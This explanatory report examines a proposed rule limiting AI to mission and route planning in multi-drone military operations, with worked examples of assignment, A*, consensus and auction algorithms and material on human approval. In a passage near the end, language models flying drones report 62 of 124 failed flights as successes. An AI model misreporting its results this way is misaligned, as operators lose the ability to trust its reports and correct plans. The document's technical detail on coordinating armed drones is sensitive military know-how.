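# Limiting AI to mission and route planning in multi-drone operations, and the risks of drones that coordinate themselves

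## What the rule would allow and what it would forbid

The planning-only limit is a proposed rule for missions that use several drones. It would let artificial intelligence (AI) plan the mission and routes beforehand, for a person to approve and the drones to follow. It would forbid the drones to coordinate themselves, which means using AI on board to divide the work among themselves and divide it again as things change. A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard that a person steers from a distance or that steers itself. The word covers craft on land, at sea and in the air, as it does in the glossary that Brookings (2024) published for a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts.

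### The decisions inside one mission

Suppose a navy sends eight drones along sixty kilometres of coast to find a boat that has been laying mines. Six carry cameras, one carries a radio relay that keeps the others in touch with the ship, and one carries a small missile.

A commander sets the goal of finding the boat, and specifies that the search should run from dawn until ten o'clock and keep clear of the fishing village halfway along the coast. The commander hands the mission to an operator, the person responsible for directing or supervising the vehicles while it lasts. A person or a program then matches vehicles to tasks, which is called task allocation. An even split would give each camera drone ten kilometres of coast, but a drone with a low battery might get six and its neighbour fourteen. The next step is route planning, which means computing the path each vehicle takes between points,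 given the terrain, threats, fuel and no-go areas. Here the village is a no-go area, and cliffs at the northern end block the radio.

Mission planning is the wider job of deciding which tasks the group will do, in what order, with which vehicle and under what limits. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* gives a similar definition, which covers assigning assets to targets in order of priority and routing them there. It describes the routing as "dynamic", so the ordinary military sense of "planning" may already extend past launch.

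The drones take off. Around seven o'clock, drones 3 and 4 reach the shared edge of their stretches at the same time, and one has to climb twenty metres to avoid a collision. At 7:40, drone 4 loses power and falls into the sea, leaving ten kilometres of coast without camera coverage. Covering the gap requires replanning, which means changing tasks or routes after the mission has begun. A computer on the ship could suggest that drones 3 and 5 each take half of the gap, and wait for the operator to agree. It could also order the change without waiting. Or drones 3 and 5 could compare battery levels over the radio and divide the gap themselves, with the operator learning of it afterwards or not at all. This last option is autonomous coordination, in which vehicles exchange information and change one another's tasks, routes or timing without a person approving each change.

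Later, the camera on drone 6 picks up a grey hull. A person or software identifies it as the minelayer rather than a trawler. The next step is the decision to fire, which starts an engagement, meaning the use of force against a target.

The planning-only limit applies to the middle of this sequence. The commander still sets the goal, and other rules have to cover the decisions to identify the boat and to fire on it. In the middle, whether the rule allows a calculation depends less on what the software computes than on who may act on the result. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the British defence ministry's rulebook for AI, lists task allocation as an example of decision support, next to logistics planning. In that setting, a computer gives the staff a list of which vehicle should go where. If drones 3 and 5 run the same calculation on board and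 act on the answer themselves, it becomes coordination, which the rule would forbid.

### Many drones, coordinating drones and drones that choose targets

It is more useful here to reserve "swarm" for a group of vehicles that coordinate their behaviour autonomously, although news reports use the word for almost any large group of drones. Size does not determine whether a group is a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that some experts would call two robots a swarm while others require at least forty.

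The 1,218 drones in the show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea were not a swarm, because an external computer commanded each one. Intel, which made the drones, said the group had "zero percent decision-making autonomy" (quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli). Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, also excludes the drones in an Indian military demonstration, because they did not interact, and those in a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, because people flew them by remote control. She concedes that the boundary can blur, since one application can now send commands to many drones at once.

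The planning-only limit would still allow mass attacks by drones that don't coordinate with each other, and these can do a great deal of harm. In June 2025 Iran launched more than a hundred drones at Israel, some of them Shahed-136s, over a distance of 1,700 kilometres. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that a Shahed's crew uploads its route before launch, as a list of latitudes, longitudes and altitudes, and that the drone generally cannot send information back or receive a new course. Such an attack is effective because the defenders have to sort through a crowd of identical radar blips. Under the limit, AI could plan every route and a commander could approve them, since no drone would alter another's path.

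Choosing targets is a separate matter. The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A single drone can meet this definition. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so with the help of a map drawn by a person. The planning-only limit would not apply to that drone, because it had no other drones to coordinate with.

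Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, also in June 2025, shows how easily the categories are confused. Operators flew 117 small quadcopters against Russian bombers on their airfields. Where the radio link lagged or failed, software aboard each drone took over and steered it to a weak point on the aircraft, which it recognised from images of such bombers. Each drone acted independently of the other 116, so the operation combined large numbers with a limited kind of machine targeting but no coordination between the machines. Scientific American therefore seems wrong to treat this targeting ability as the threshold at which a swarm becomes more than a mass launch.

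The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme is a better example of coordination among weapons. In trials in 2021, four small bombs, dropped together, communicated to decide which bomb would hit which target. They would still have been coordinating if a person had written the whole list of targets, and the same principle applies to drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a drone equivalent in which an operator picks the target and authorises the group to attack, and the group selects which member will do it based on distance and payload. The planning-only limit would forbid this even though a human chose the target. It would also forbid a group of unarmed drones from redividing a search for a missing hiker.

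So coordination and target selection can each occur without the other. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, discusses them separately for much the same reason. It argues that a group of armed autonomous drones has every problem of a single autonomous weapon and some of its own, such as what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the rest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, the AI company Anthropic relied on a similar distinction in early 2026 when it offered its model Claude to coordinate a fleet of drones but not to choose targets.

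Ekelhof and Persi Paoli in 2020, and Verbruggen in 2021, wrote that no military was using swarms, in the narrow sense, in operations. By September 2026, Fink and Westlake were reporting in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine was already using them. Armies want to go much further, with masses of drones that complete whole missions without human control, but according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, present drones cannot yet do that consistently.

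### Three readings of the limit

When the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones released from a canister on an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed, because the drones chose their own paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that the planners had to get used to the idea that "you need a box", meaning a volume of space and a span of time within which software controls what the drones do.

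The planning-only limit requires a flight plan but leaves open who may rewrite it once the drones are in the air. What the limit allows and forbids depends a good deal on the answer. In all three readings below, a person approves the first plan before launch.

(a) AI plans only before launch. After that, any new plan comes from a person. When drone 4 falls into the sea, the operator reassigns its stretch by hand or accepts the gap. The original plan may contain a fixed branch, such as an instruction that drone 5 flies the northern half if drone 4 fails, because a person has read that branch and agreed to it. (A plan with thousands of branches would strain this reading, since nobody could read them all.)

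(b) AI may also replan during the mission, but a person must approve each new plan. For example, the ship's computer proposes to divide the gap between drones 3 and 5, and nothing happens until the operator agrees. Human approval here means that a plan or action goes ahead only if someone with the time and information to refuse it agrees. A countdown after which the change takes effect anyway would not count as approval, nor would a stop button on a system that otherwise runs by itself.

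(c) A central planner may replan without approval, but the vehicles may not negotiate among themselves. The ship's computer reassigns the stretch at once while the operator watches. It sends new orders to drones 3 and 5, which send none to each other.

These correspond fairly well to arrangements that engineers already use. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes missions with predefined flight paths, central control from a ground station or a single control drone, and distributed control, in which the drones communicate and collaborate. Predefined paths satisfy every reading. Central control from the ground satisfies reading (c), and also reading (b) if a person approves each change. Distributed control is what the limit would forbid. (GAO applies the word "swarm" to all of these arrangements.)

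Reading (c) is much looser than reading (b), and it makes sense only if the planner is outside the group, on the ship or on the ground. In the central control that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the robots do not collaborate directly, and everything passes through one controller, which is itself one of the robots. If an enemy destroys it, control can pass to the robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. If a planner aboard drone 1 gives drone 5 a new task, one vehicle is changing another's task without a person approving it, which is autonomous coordination as defined above.

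The rule needs an exception for avoiding collisions under every reading. Taken literally, a ban on vehicles altering one another's routes would stop drones 3 and 4 from sharing their positions and moving apart, which nobody would want. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that drones on fixed paths may have some limited awareness of their neighbours for this purpose without collaborating more fully. A workable test is whether the drone returns to its approved route afterwards and keeps its task.

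Wood and colleagues argue that debates about military technology should avoid the term "AI" as far as possible and name the particular systems at issue. A ban on "AI coordination", for example, might miss two drones that divide a gap by comparing battery readings, which takes no intelligence in any ordinary sense. The limit works better as a restriction on what vehicles may do to one another's orders, whatever software they run.

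### Why anyone would want it, and where it stands

A person who approves a plan can see where each vehicle is supposed to go and can answer for the plan, while a computer still does the planning at its own speed. Seeing the routes and answering for them become harder once the vehicles change the plan among themselves, because there is no general method for explaining how rules for individual robots produce the group's behaviour, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found.

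No law or treaty appears to contain the limit in these words, so it is best to treat it as a proposal, though parts of it are easier to find. The US military research agency DARPA built something like reading (b) into a programme called CODE, in which the vehicles recommend actions and a human supervisor approves them, rejects them or tells the group to collect more data. The match is partial because the CODE vehicles also coordinate with one another. Some companies, including OpenAI, have set their own limits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that in one US drone project, OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions.

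Under the best-known American rule on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve weapon systems that select and engage targets autonomously, with some exceptions. Coordination alone does not trigger this review. The same department is running a $100 million contest for software that would go well past planning. According to NextGen Defense, a trade publication, the software must take spoken or typed commands and coordinate a whole fleet of air, ground and sea drones in real time.

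## How AI plans missions and routes for several vehicles

Software that plans for a group of drones usually works in stages, and mathematicians developed the methods for several of them long before today's AI. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of planning systems for drone fleets, describes a common sequence. The planner turns a description of the mission into a set of tasks, matches the tasks to drones, finds a path for each drone and puts the paths on a timetable. Then the drones fly, and a person or a program monitors them. Each stage produces a result that someone can inspect before the next one starts.

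IEEE's *Mission Planning* lists the information a planner needs at the outset: terrain, threats, the vehicles' capabilities, when they can communicate, and logistics. Weather and fuel matter a great deal for small drones, since a strong headwind can drain a battery halfway through a search.

The software treats some of this information as constraints, which no plan may break. In the coastal search described earlier, every route has to stay out of the no-go area around the fishing village, and every drone has to land with some charge left. The software treats the rest as quantities to keep low, such as time, battery use and the risk of detection, and trades them against one another. Han and colleagues combine these quantities into a single sum, giving each its own weight. The weights are a matter of judgment. If a staff officer doubles the weight on detection, the software may send every drone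 on a longer route, and a commander who sees only the finished map may not know why.

### Matching drones to tasks

Suppose the ship has three camera drones, A, B and C, ready to search three areas. The planner has estimated how many minutes each drone would take to reach each area.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone B | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone C | 5 | 9 | 12 |

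Assigning the shortest trip first is an obvious method, but it can make the total travel time longer than necessary. Drone A can reach area 1 in 4 minutes, so it goes there. The shortest remaining time is drone B's 5 minutes to area 2, which leaves drone C with a 12-minute trip to area 3, for a total of 21 minutes. The best plan sends A to area 3, B to area 2 and C to area 1, for a total of 17 minutes. The first assignment caused the problem, because sending A to its nearest area left the most distant one to C, the drone that takes longest to get there.

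Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of sending drone $i$ to area $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if the drone goes there and 0 if it does not. The task is then to find

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The first condition gives each area exactly one drone, and the second gives each drone exactly one area.

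Three drones and three areas allow only six plans, which a person could check, but twenty of each allow about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best plan without checking them all. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 and named it for two Hungarians whose work he had built on. It relies on every plan using exactly one number from each row and one from each column. Subtracting the same amount from every number in a row therefore lowers every plan's total by that amount, so the best plan stays the same.

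In the table, take 4 off drone A's row, 5 off B's and 5 off C's, and then take 3 off the column for area 3. No number falls below zero, and there are now zeros at A1, A3, B2 and C1. Sending A to area 3, B to area 2 and C to area 1 uses only zeros, so no other plan can beat it. The amounts taken off add up to its real cost, 4 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 17. (Often the first zeros don't make up a complete plan, and the algorithm then shifts further amounts between rows and columns until they do.)

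A commander might care more about how soon the last area has a drone over it than about total minutes. The plan should then minimise the longest time instead of the total. Here both aims lead to the same plan, with the last drone arriving after 7 minutes, but they often conflict.

Mendes Pedro and Schulte's *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* describes a planner with a different aim, to maximize the probability that the mission succeeds. It is for helicopter pilots who manage a team of drones while flying. The pilot chooses an objective such as reconnaissance from a menu, marks the area, and sets how accurate the search should be and how much time to give it. The software assigns the drones and returns a plan that the pilot can adjust. For a coordinated attack, the pilot selects the targets by hand, and the software computes paths and speeds so that the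 drones reach them at the same moment. Mendes Pedro and Schulte plan to have German Army pilots test the concept in a cockpit simulator. The planning-only limit would allow even the coordinated attack, provided that the drones kept to the plan and did not adjust one another's timing on the way.

### Finding the routes

The minutes in the table usually come from a route search. A straight line from drone C to area 3 might cross high ground or the village, so the planner covers the map with points, links neighbouring points, and scores each link by time, fuel or danger. It then looks for the chain of links from start to finish with the lowest total score. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020), in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles*, list this kind of graph search as one of three main families of method. The second treats obstacles as if they repelled the vehicle, and the third improves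 a population of candidate routes by a process modelled on evolution.

The best-known graph search is A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968. It keeps a list of partial routes and scores each one as

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come, often based on the straight-line distance. At every step it extends the route with the lowest score. Say one partial route has used 3 minutes and needs at least 6 more, while another has used 5 and needs at least 2 more. A* extends the second, since 7 is less than 9. If that route then meets a cliff and its score climbs past 9, the search returns to the first. As long as the estimate is never higher than the true remaining cost, the first complete route to reach the top of the list is a cheapest one. Without the estimate, the search would still find that route, but it would waste time exploring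 in every direction.

Most missions give each drone several stops, and then the order of the stops matters too. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, with several salesmen. Kwan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Onboard Mission Replanning for Adaptive Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, count the possible plans for $n$ jobs and $m$ drones in their version of it as

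$$\frac{(n+m-1)!}{(m-1)!}.$$

Three drones with eight jobs have 1,814,400 possible plans, and Kwan and colleagues needed about a minute on a powerful graphics processor to evaluate them all. Six drones with 24 jobs have about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible plans, which would take tens of quadrillions of years to evaluate at the same speed.

Exact solvers can rule out most plans without evaluating them, but their running time still rises steeply with the number of stops, and no known method is both exact and fast in every case. Planners therefore generally use heuristics, which find good plans without proving that they are the best. One of the strongest, LKH3, starts with a draft plan and keeps swapping links between stops as long as the swaps make the plan shorter.

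### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times in simulation, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts itself towards the choices that scored well. This training is slow, but it happens before the mission. The trained program can then produce a plan almost immediately, which is useful when an earlier plan fails partway through.

Kwan and colleagues built their planner for when a drone is lost or a new task comes up mid-mission. The drones are scattered by then, so the planner starts each route from the drone's current position. It also allows for tasks of different durations and splits each task into pieces so that two drones can share a task. A neural network takes the positions and durations as input and assigns pieces to the first drone one at a time until it sends that drone home, then does the same for the next. The network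 was trained to minimize the time the slowest drone took. Training on a million invented scenarios took about an hour.

The team first tested the method on 300 scenarios with three drones and four tasks, few enough to compare the network's plan with every possible one. In 89.3 per cent of the scenarios, the network's plan closed at least nine tenths of the gap between a typical random plan and the best one. The team also trained a single network to handle up to six drones and six tasks. The missions it planned lasted 7.1 per cent longer on average than LKH3's. But on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, it ran 85 to 370 times faster than LKH3, taking 0.007 seconds in one case where LKH3 took 2.7 seconds.

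In these simulations, the drones flew at constant speed in a ten-metre square, with no limit on fuel. They also all shared the same perfect knowledge of the situation, which a group tends to lose when something goes wrong.

Under the planning-only limit, speed matters less if a person has to approve each new plan, as in reading (b). Approval will take much longer than 2.7 seconds, so the operator may as well use the slower program and get a slightly better plan. Speed is a larger advantage aboard a drone with a small computer and no time to wait. Kwan and colleagues want to run the faster program there because links to the ground can be slow or fragile, but doing so without approval would break the limit.

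A January 2024 RAND study compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for routing a group of aircraft through enemy air defences. The AI usually produced worse routes, which did not surprise the researchers because optimisation methods are designed for well-defined problems. But the AI could respond better when the situation changed, for example when a new threat appeared. RAND recommended that the US Air Force use reinforcement learning for the dynamic routing of uncrewed vehicles, with operators reviewing the routes. A headquarters could then send out a new flight plan in seconds rather than minutes. Even a mediocre plan would give operators something to act on while they made a better one by their usual methods.

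That is close to reading (b). But RAND's recommendation also covers software aboard a drone, and in that case it is harder to see how an operator could judge a route before the drone started flying it.

### Turning an order into a plan

All of these methods need areas, deadlines and numbers as input, so someone has to translate an order such as "search the coast north of the village before ten" into that form. Language models can now do much of this translation. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) gives the example of an order to fly over the west side of a bridge and take a photo, which a model splits into an action, a target location and a type of mission.

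In the usual design, the model's output then goes to ordinary planning software. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025) put a language model in front of three programs. The first chooses the points to visit, the second computes the waypoints between them, and the third turns the waypoints into a trajectory the aircraft can fly. On medium- and long-range missions between 2,000 pairs of American airports, the system succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time and turned an instruction into a trajectory in under three seconds. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) used a similar design for groups, turning one instruction into a search by several drones. Over 255 simulated missions, with three different language models, the drones located the incident 95.7 per cent of the time.

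Han and colleagues think language models are easiest to justify when they plan missions rather than control flight directly, and when other software checks their output. The checks matter because a plan can seem sound in writing but be impossible to fly.

In its ASCEND project, MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave language models more of the planning work. Its engineers divide planning into retrieving information about weather, adversaries and no-fly zones, weighing it against the mission's goals, and generating a route. A human expert normally does all of this, and may soon have to do it for hundreds or thousands of missions while tracking which information went into each. ASCEND used three AI agents instead. One searched a store of documents, one produced the flight plan, and the third managed the other two and signaled when they had finished.

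In the test the laboratory describes, the agents had to plan a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles, and back. They found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and stayed within the altitude limits. The test covered one route for one aircraft, so it provides little evidence of how often such agents make mistakes. Daniel Stabile, who worked on the project, said he could not get a small, cheap model to plan missions at all and had to pay for a larger one. Since October 2025 the team has been adapting the work for a Federal Aviation Administration programme on new aircraft routes.

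### Checking, approving and uploading the plan

Before anyone approves the plan, software can check it against the constraints, such as whether every drone has enough battery to get home and whether any two drones would come too close to each other. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a similar system they built for language models that fly drones by issuing commands. Before a command reaches the aircraft, the system checks it against rules the model cannot change. In 110 simulated trials of the flight boundary, the models declined to cross it in 48, and the rules blocked them in the other 62.

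A person then reviews the plan. According to IEEE, software usually works through the enormous number of possible routes and allocations, while commanders compare the alternatives and apply judgment. After approval, the operator uploads to each drone its waypoints, heights and times, and instructions for what to do if it loses contact. From then on, the drone is automatic rather than autonomous, as MahmoudZadeh and colleagues define those terms, because it carries out its commands exactly and does not choose among alternatives.

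### Where plans go wrong

A plan is based on information that starts to go out of date as soon as the planner has finished. The wind rises, or the boat that the drones are looking for moves. *Intra-Robot Replanning and Learning for Multi-Robot Teams in Complex Dynamic Domains*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, treats this as unavoidable for any central planner, because the planner's model of the world is incomplete and some of its assumptions will be false. The problem is worst under water. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues write that autonomous submarines can exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission, so a plan has to work for the whole trip.

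Even with fresh data, the constraints may be wrong. If a planner draws the no-go area around last year's village boundary, a route over the new houses passes every check. In reinforcement learning, the score used in training can cause similar problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an earlier RAND study, warned that the choice of score can drastically change what the AI does, often in unexpected ways. A score that rewards speed and gives too little weight to danger could produce routes straight through air defences.

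Language models introduce errors at the start of planning. Han and colleagues write that a model may invent a constraint, misread a description of a map, or ignore a battery or weather limit, so that the optimiser then solves the wrong problem. Timing is a particular weakness. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a drone in place for about ten seconds, and the hold was within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of routine missions on one widely used autopilot, but only one did so when the length of the hold also counted. A language model has no clock, so Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that ordinary code should handle anything with a deadline.

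The models' own reports were a poor guide to what the aircraft had done. Of 124 failed flights, the models reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those 62 cases, a true but misleading message caused the error. The message was most often the word "success", which the server returned after accepting a command to move but before the drone had moved. An operator deciding whether to change a plan should therefore look at the flight data, not the model's summary.

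It is harder for reviewers to know why the software chose a route. In the announcement of the $100 million contest for fleet-coordination software, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why" (DIU, 2026). Understanding what the system will do is fairly easy before launch, since a map shows where each drone will go. How hard it is to understand why depends on the planning method. With the three drones above, a reviewer who wonders why A isn't going to its nearest area can check that every plan that sends it there takes at least 21 minutes. A neural network provides no such proof. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, lists this opacity among the main risks of using AI in military planning. A reviewer could run a conventional solver on the same problem to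 at least see how much time the network's plan wastes, but this wouldn't show whether both programs were using a bad map.

People who rely on these tools may also be poorly equipped to check their output. According to War on the Rocks, students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College knew that language models make things up, but were more likely to use one on subjects outside their expertise. They would be least likely to notice a mistake on those subjects. A reviewer who cannot tell a good route from a bad one does not know enough to approve a route.

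Even a correct, well-understood and properly approved plan can stop being usable during a mission. Suppose the operator accepts the 17-minute plan and launches the three drones. Three minutes later, drone B's motor fails and it falls into the sea. The table of minutes no longer applies, because A and C are not where they started. The operator could have the ship's computer work out a new plan, if the radio link holds. *Effective Team Coordination Through Intra-Robot Replanning to Restore Team Plan Rationale* points out that for underwater vehicles, repairing a plan centrally requires slow and expensive satellite messages. Meanwhile, drone A flies on to area 3 and drone C to area 1, as ordered. Area 2 has no drone, and neither A nor C has been told to go there.

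## How drones coordinate among themselves, and what is in service

With drone B in the sea, drones A and C could work out between themselves which of them should cover area 2, without waiting for the operator to notice the gap or the ship's computer to send new orders. Several methods make this possible, and most are simple enough to work through by hand. Movement rules keep a group together without collisions, consensus brings every drone to the same value, such as a heading, and auctions divide up tasks. Drones can also learn to coordinate in simulation, but then nobody has written down exactly what they should do.

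### Moving as a group

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a way to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. Each simulated bird followed three rules based only on the birds near it. Drones can use the same rules. Separation steers a drone away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment adjusts its heading and speed towards the average of its neighbours. Cohesion steers it towards their average position.

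Several times a second, the drone measures where its neighbours are and how they are moving, or receives these figures by radio. It works out a correction for each rule and adds all three to its velocity:

$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + w_s s_i + w_a a_i + w_c c_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the velocity of drone $i$, $s_i$, $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the corrections for separation, alignment and cohesion, and each $w$ is a weight.

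For example, three drones might be flying north side by side, with 10 metres between the left and middle drones and 30 metres between the middle and right ones. They are supposed to stay at least 15 metres apart. Alignment has no effect, since they are all flying the same way. The middle drone is too close to the left one, so separation pushes it right. Cohesion does too, because the midpoint between its neighbours is 10 metres to its right. Separation pushes the left drone left, but cohesion pulls it right, towards the midpoint between its own neighbours, 25 metres away. The weights given to the two rules determine which way it moves. If cohesion has too much weight, the group bunches up and drones may collide, while too much weight on separation makes the group scatter.

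Good weights are hard to find for real drones because the drones measure positions inexactly and respond late. A Budapest team led by Gábor Vásárhelyi used an evolutionary search in simulation to tune the settings, and reported in 2018 that it had flown 30 quadcopters outdoors as a flock.

As with Perdix, an operator can approve the rules and a volume of airspace, but not a route for each drone. Separation alone can fit the planning-only limit's exception for avoiding collisions. Alignment and cohesion don't fit it, because they keep changing a drone's path in response to the other drones, and there may be no approved route to return to. They also wouldn't help with area 2, because they would keep A and C together when a search needs them apart.

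### Settling on one number

Drones that work together often need to use the same figure, such as a heading, an arrival time or an estimate of where a boat is. In a consensus method, each drone starts with its own value and repeatedly moves it towards the values of its neighbours:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \varepsilon \sum_j a_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

The value of drone $i$ after $t$ rounds is $x_i(t)$. The term $a_{ij}$ is 1 if drone $i$ receives drone $j$'s value and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size.

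Suppose three drones have headings of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each receives the values of the other two, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The first drone is 30 degrees from one neighbour and 60 from the other, so it adds a tenth of 90 and turns to 9 degrees. The middle drone's differences cancel, so it stays at 30. The third turns to 51. After the second round, the headings are 15.3, 30 and 44.7. Each round reduces the drones' distance from the average by 30 per cent, and after ten rounds all three are within a degree of 30.

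The drones agree on a heading only if the step $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If $\varepsilon$ were one third, they would all reach 30 degrees in a single round. At two thirds, the outer two would swap headings every round, and above that their headings would swing further apart each round.

The radio links also affect how quickly the drones settle and on what heading. If the outer drones could each reach only the middle one, the group would still settle at 30 degrees, but with the same step of 0.1 it would take 33 rounds instead of ten to get within a degree. If the third drone lost contact altogether, the other two would settle at 15 degrees while it carried on at 60. If the first drone sent its heading but did not adjust to the others', the whole group would end up at 0. Engineers can use this to make a group follow a leader, but one faulty or hijacked drone can pull the rest off course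 in the same way.

(Real software can't average headings quite this simply. The plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is south, when both drones are flying almost due north. The usual solution is to average the directions as arrows.)

Drones can also share facts rather than averages. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account of software for military drones, describes a list of sightings that each drone stores on board. The drone sends updates to the ground station and to other drones when it has a radio link, and otherwise saves them to send later. The lists eventually match, but until then two drones may be working from different information about the same area.

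### Dividing the work by auction

Drones A and C could not use consensus to decide which of them should go to area 2, since the decision requires them to do different things. They could use an auction instead, in which each drone announces how much of a resource, such as time or battery charge, it would use on a task, and the drone that would use the least takes the task.

Drones A and C stop receiving B's regular signal, and the software on each marks area 2 as open. Each drone then bids its travel time to area 2. Their real travel times have changed after three minutes of flying, but for simplicity this example uses the times in the original table, so A bids 8 minutes and C bids 9. Each drone compares the two bids and applies the rule that the lowest wins, so both reach the same answer and A goes to area 2. The drones do not need an auctioneer, but they do need a rule for ties, such as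 giving the task to the drone with the lower serial number.

But drone A already had the task of searching area 3. It can either leave that area without a drone or search both areas in turn. A better bid would be the time that area 2 adds to the drone's whole route, which depends on the distances between areas as well as the distance from the drone.

The result also depends on whether the messages arrive. If neither bid arrives, each drone knows only its own bid, treats it as the lowest, and goes to area 2. Engineers can prevent this by making each drone wait for the other's bid before it moves, but then neither goes. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether they would rather risk sending two drones or none. If the drones don't wait and only A's bid of 8 arrives, C stays on course and A goes alone, as it should. If only C's bid of 9 arrives, both go.

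Even with perfect radio, a simple auction can miss the best plan. If all three drones were still flying and the lowest bid won every time, they would arrive at the 21-minute plan described earlier, with C making the 12-minute trip to area 3. In 1979, Dimitri Bertsekas, an engineer at MIT, devised a version that avoids this by adding penalty minutes to an area as drones bid for it. Area 1 is the quickest to reach for both A and C. A's next choice, area 3, would take it only 3 minutes longer, whereas C's next choice would take 4 minutes longer. Their bids raise the penalty on area 1 past 3 minutes, which makes area 3 the better choice for A. C keeps area 1, B stays with area 2, and the total is 17 minutes, the lowest possible.

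Under reading (b) of the planning-only limit, A and C could send these bids to the ship and let the operator approve the result, but they could not act on the bids independently.

### Coordination learned in simulation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several drones learn together through trial and error in simulation, as a single planner does. Each drone carries a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in sensor readings and any incoming messages and outputs an action. The group shares one score, which might drop by one point for every minute an area goes unsearched and by fifty for a collision.

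Training a group is harder than training one drone. If A turns towards area 2 while C flies in pointless circles, both receive the same score, and the training program has to work out which of them earned it. The drones' policies also change at the same time, so a move that worked well for A may stop working once C behaves differently. A common remedy is to train the drones with a second network that has access to the whole simulated map and estimates how much each action helped. In flight, the drones rely on their own sensors and messages instead.

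A trained group might cover for B without an auction. A might turn as soon as B's signal stops, while C stays where it is because it was trained on many similar cases. This can work when the radio fails, since the drones may not need to exchange bids.

When something goes wrong, a learned policy is harder to correct than written rules. With written rules, an engineer can see why A won the auction by comparing the bids, 8 and 9. If a bid used the wrong battery figure, the engineer can correct that line of the program. With a learned policy, engineers chose the score and built the simulator, but nobody wrote the behaviour line by line, so there is no such line to correct. They can recreate the situation, watch what A does and retrain it, but retraining may also change its behaviour in situations they hadn't considered. An operator who approves a learned policy before launch is relying mainly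 on how the group performed in tests.

It is hard to tell how much of this is in service. Swarmer, whose software Ukraine uses in combat, reports that mission data informs its machine-learning models and lets it reproduce the performance of advanced pilots. That suggests the software learns from people's flying, but it is not evidence that the drones learned to coordinate by practising together.

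### Where the calculation runs

In a central design, one program holds all the information and sends every drone its orders. TechSpot describes a test in California of a system somewhat like this, made by the start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command phrase, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and a drone. The system then found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. A central program can compare all possible assignments, and a person can check or stop the plan in one place. But the program needs a working link to every drone, and if it fails, no drone gets new orders.

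In a leader-based design, one drone sets the course or assigns tasks and the others follow, so only the leader needs a long-range link to the operator. AFWERX (2026), the US Air Force's innovation office, listed an autonomous leader-follower formation among topics for companies to work on, partly to reduce operators' workload. The group needs a rule for replacing a lost leader. It also needs a way to handle a split, because two halves that lose contact with each other may each appoint a leader and plan for the whole mission.

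A fully distributed design has no leader, and each drone works out its own part from the messages it receives. If any one drone is lost, the others can still replan. But radio traffic grows quickly with the size of the group. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, ten drones need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. Large groups therefore tend to have each drone communicate only with its nearest neighbours, which makes agreement slower. There may be no single place with a complete and current picture of what the group is doing.

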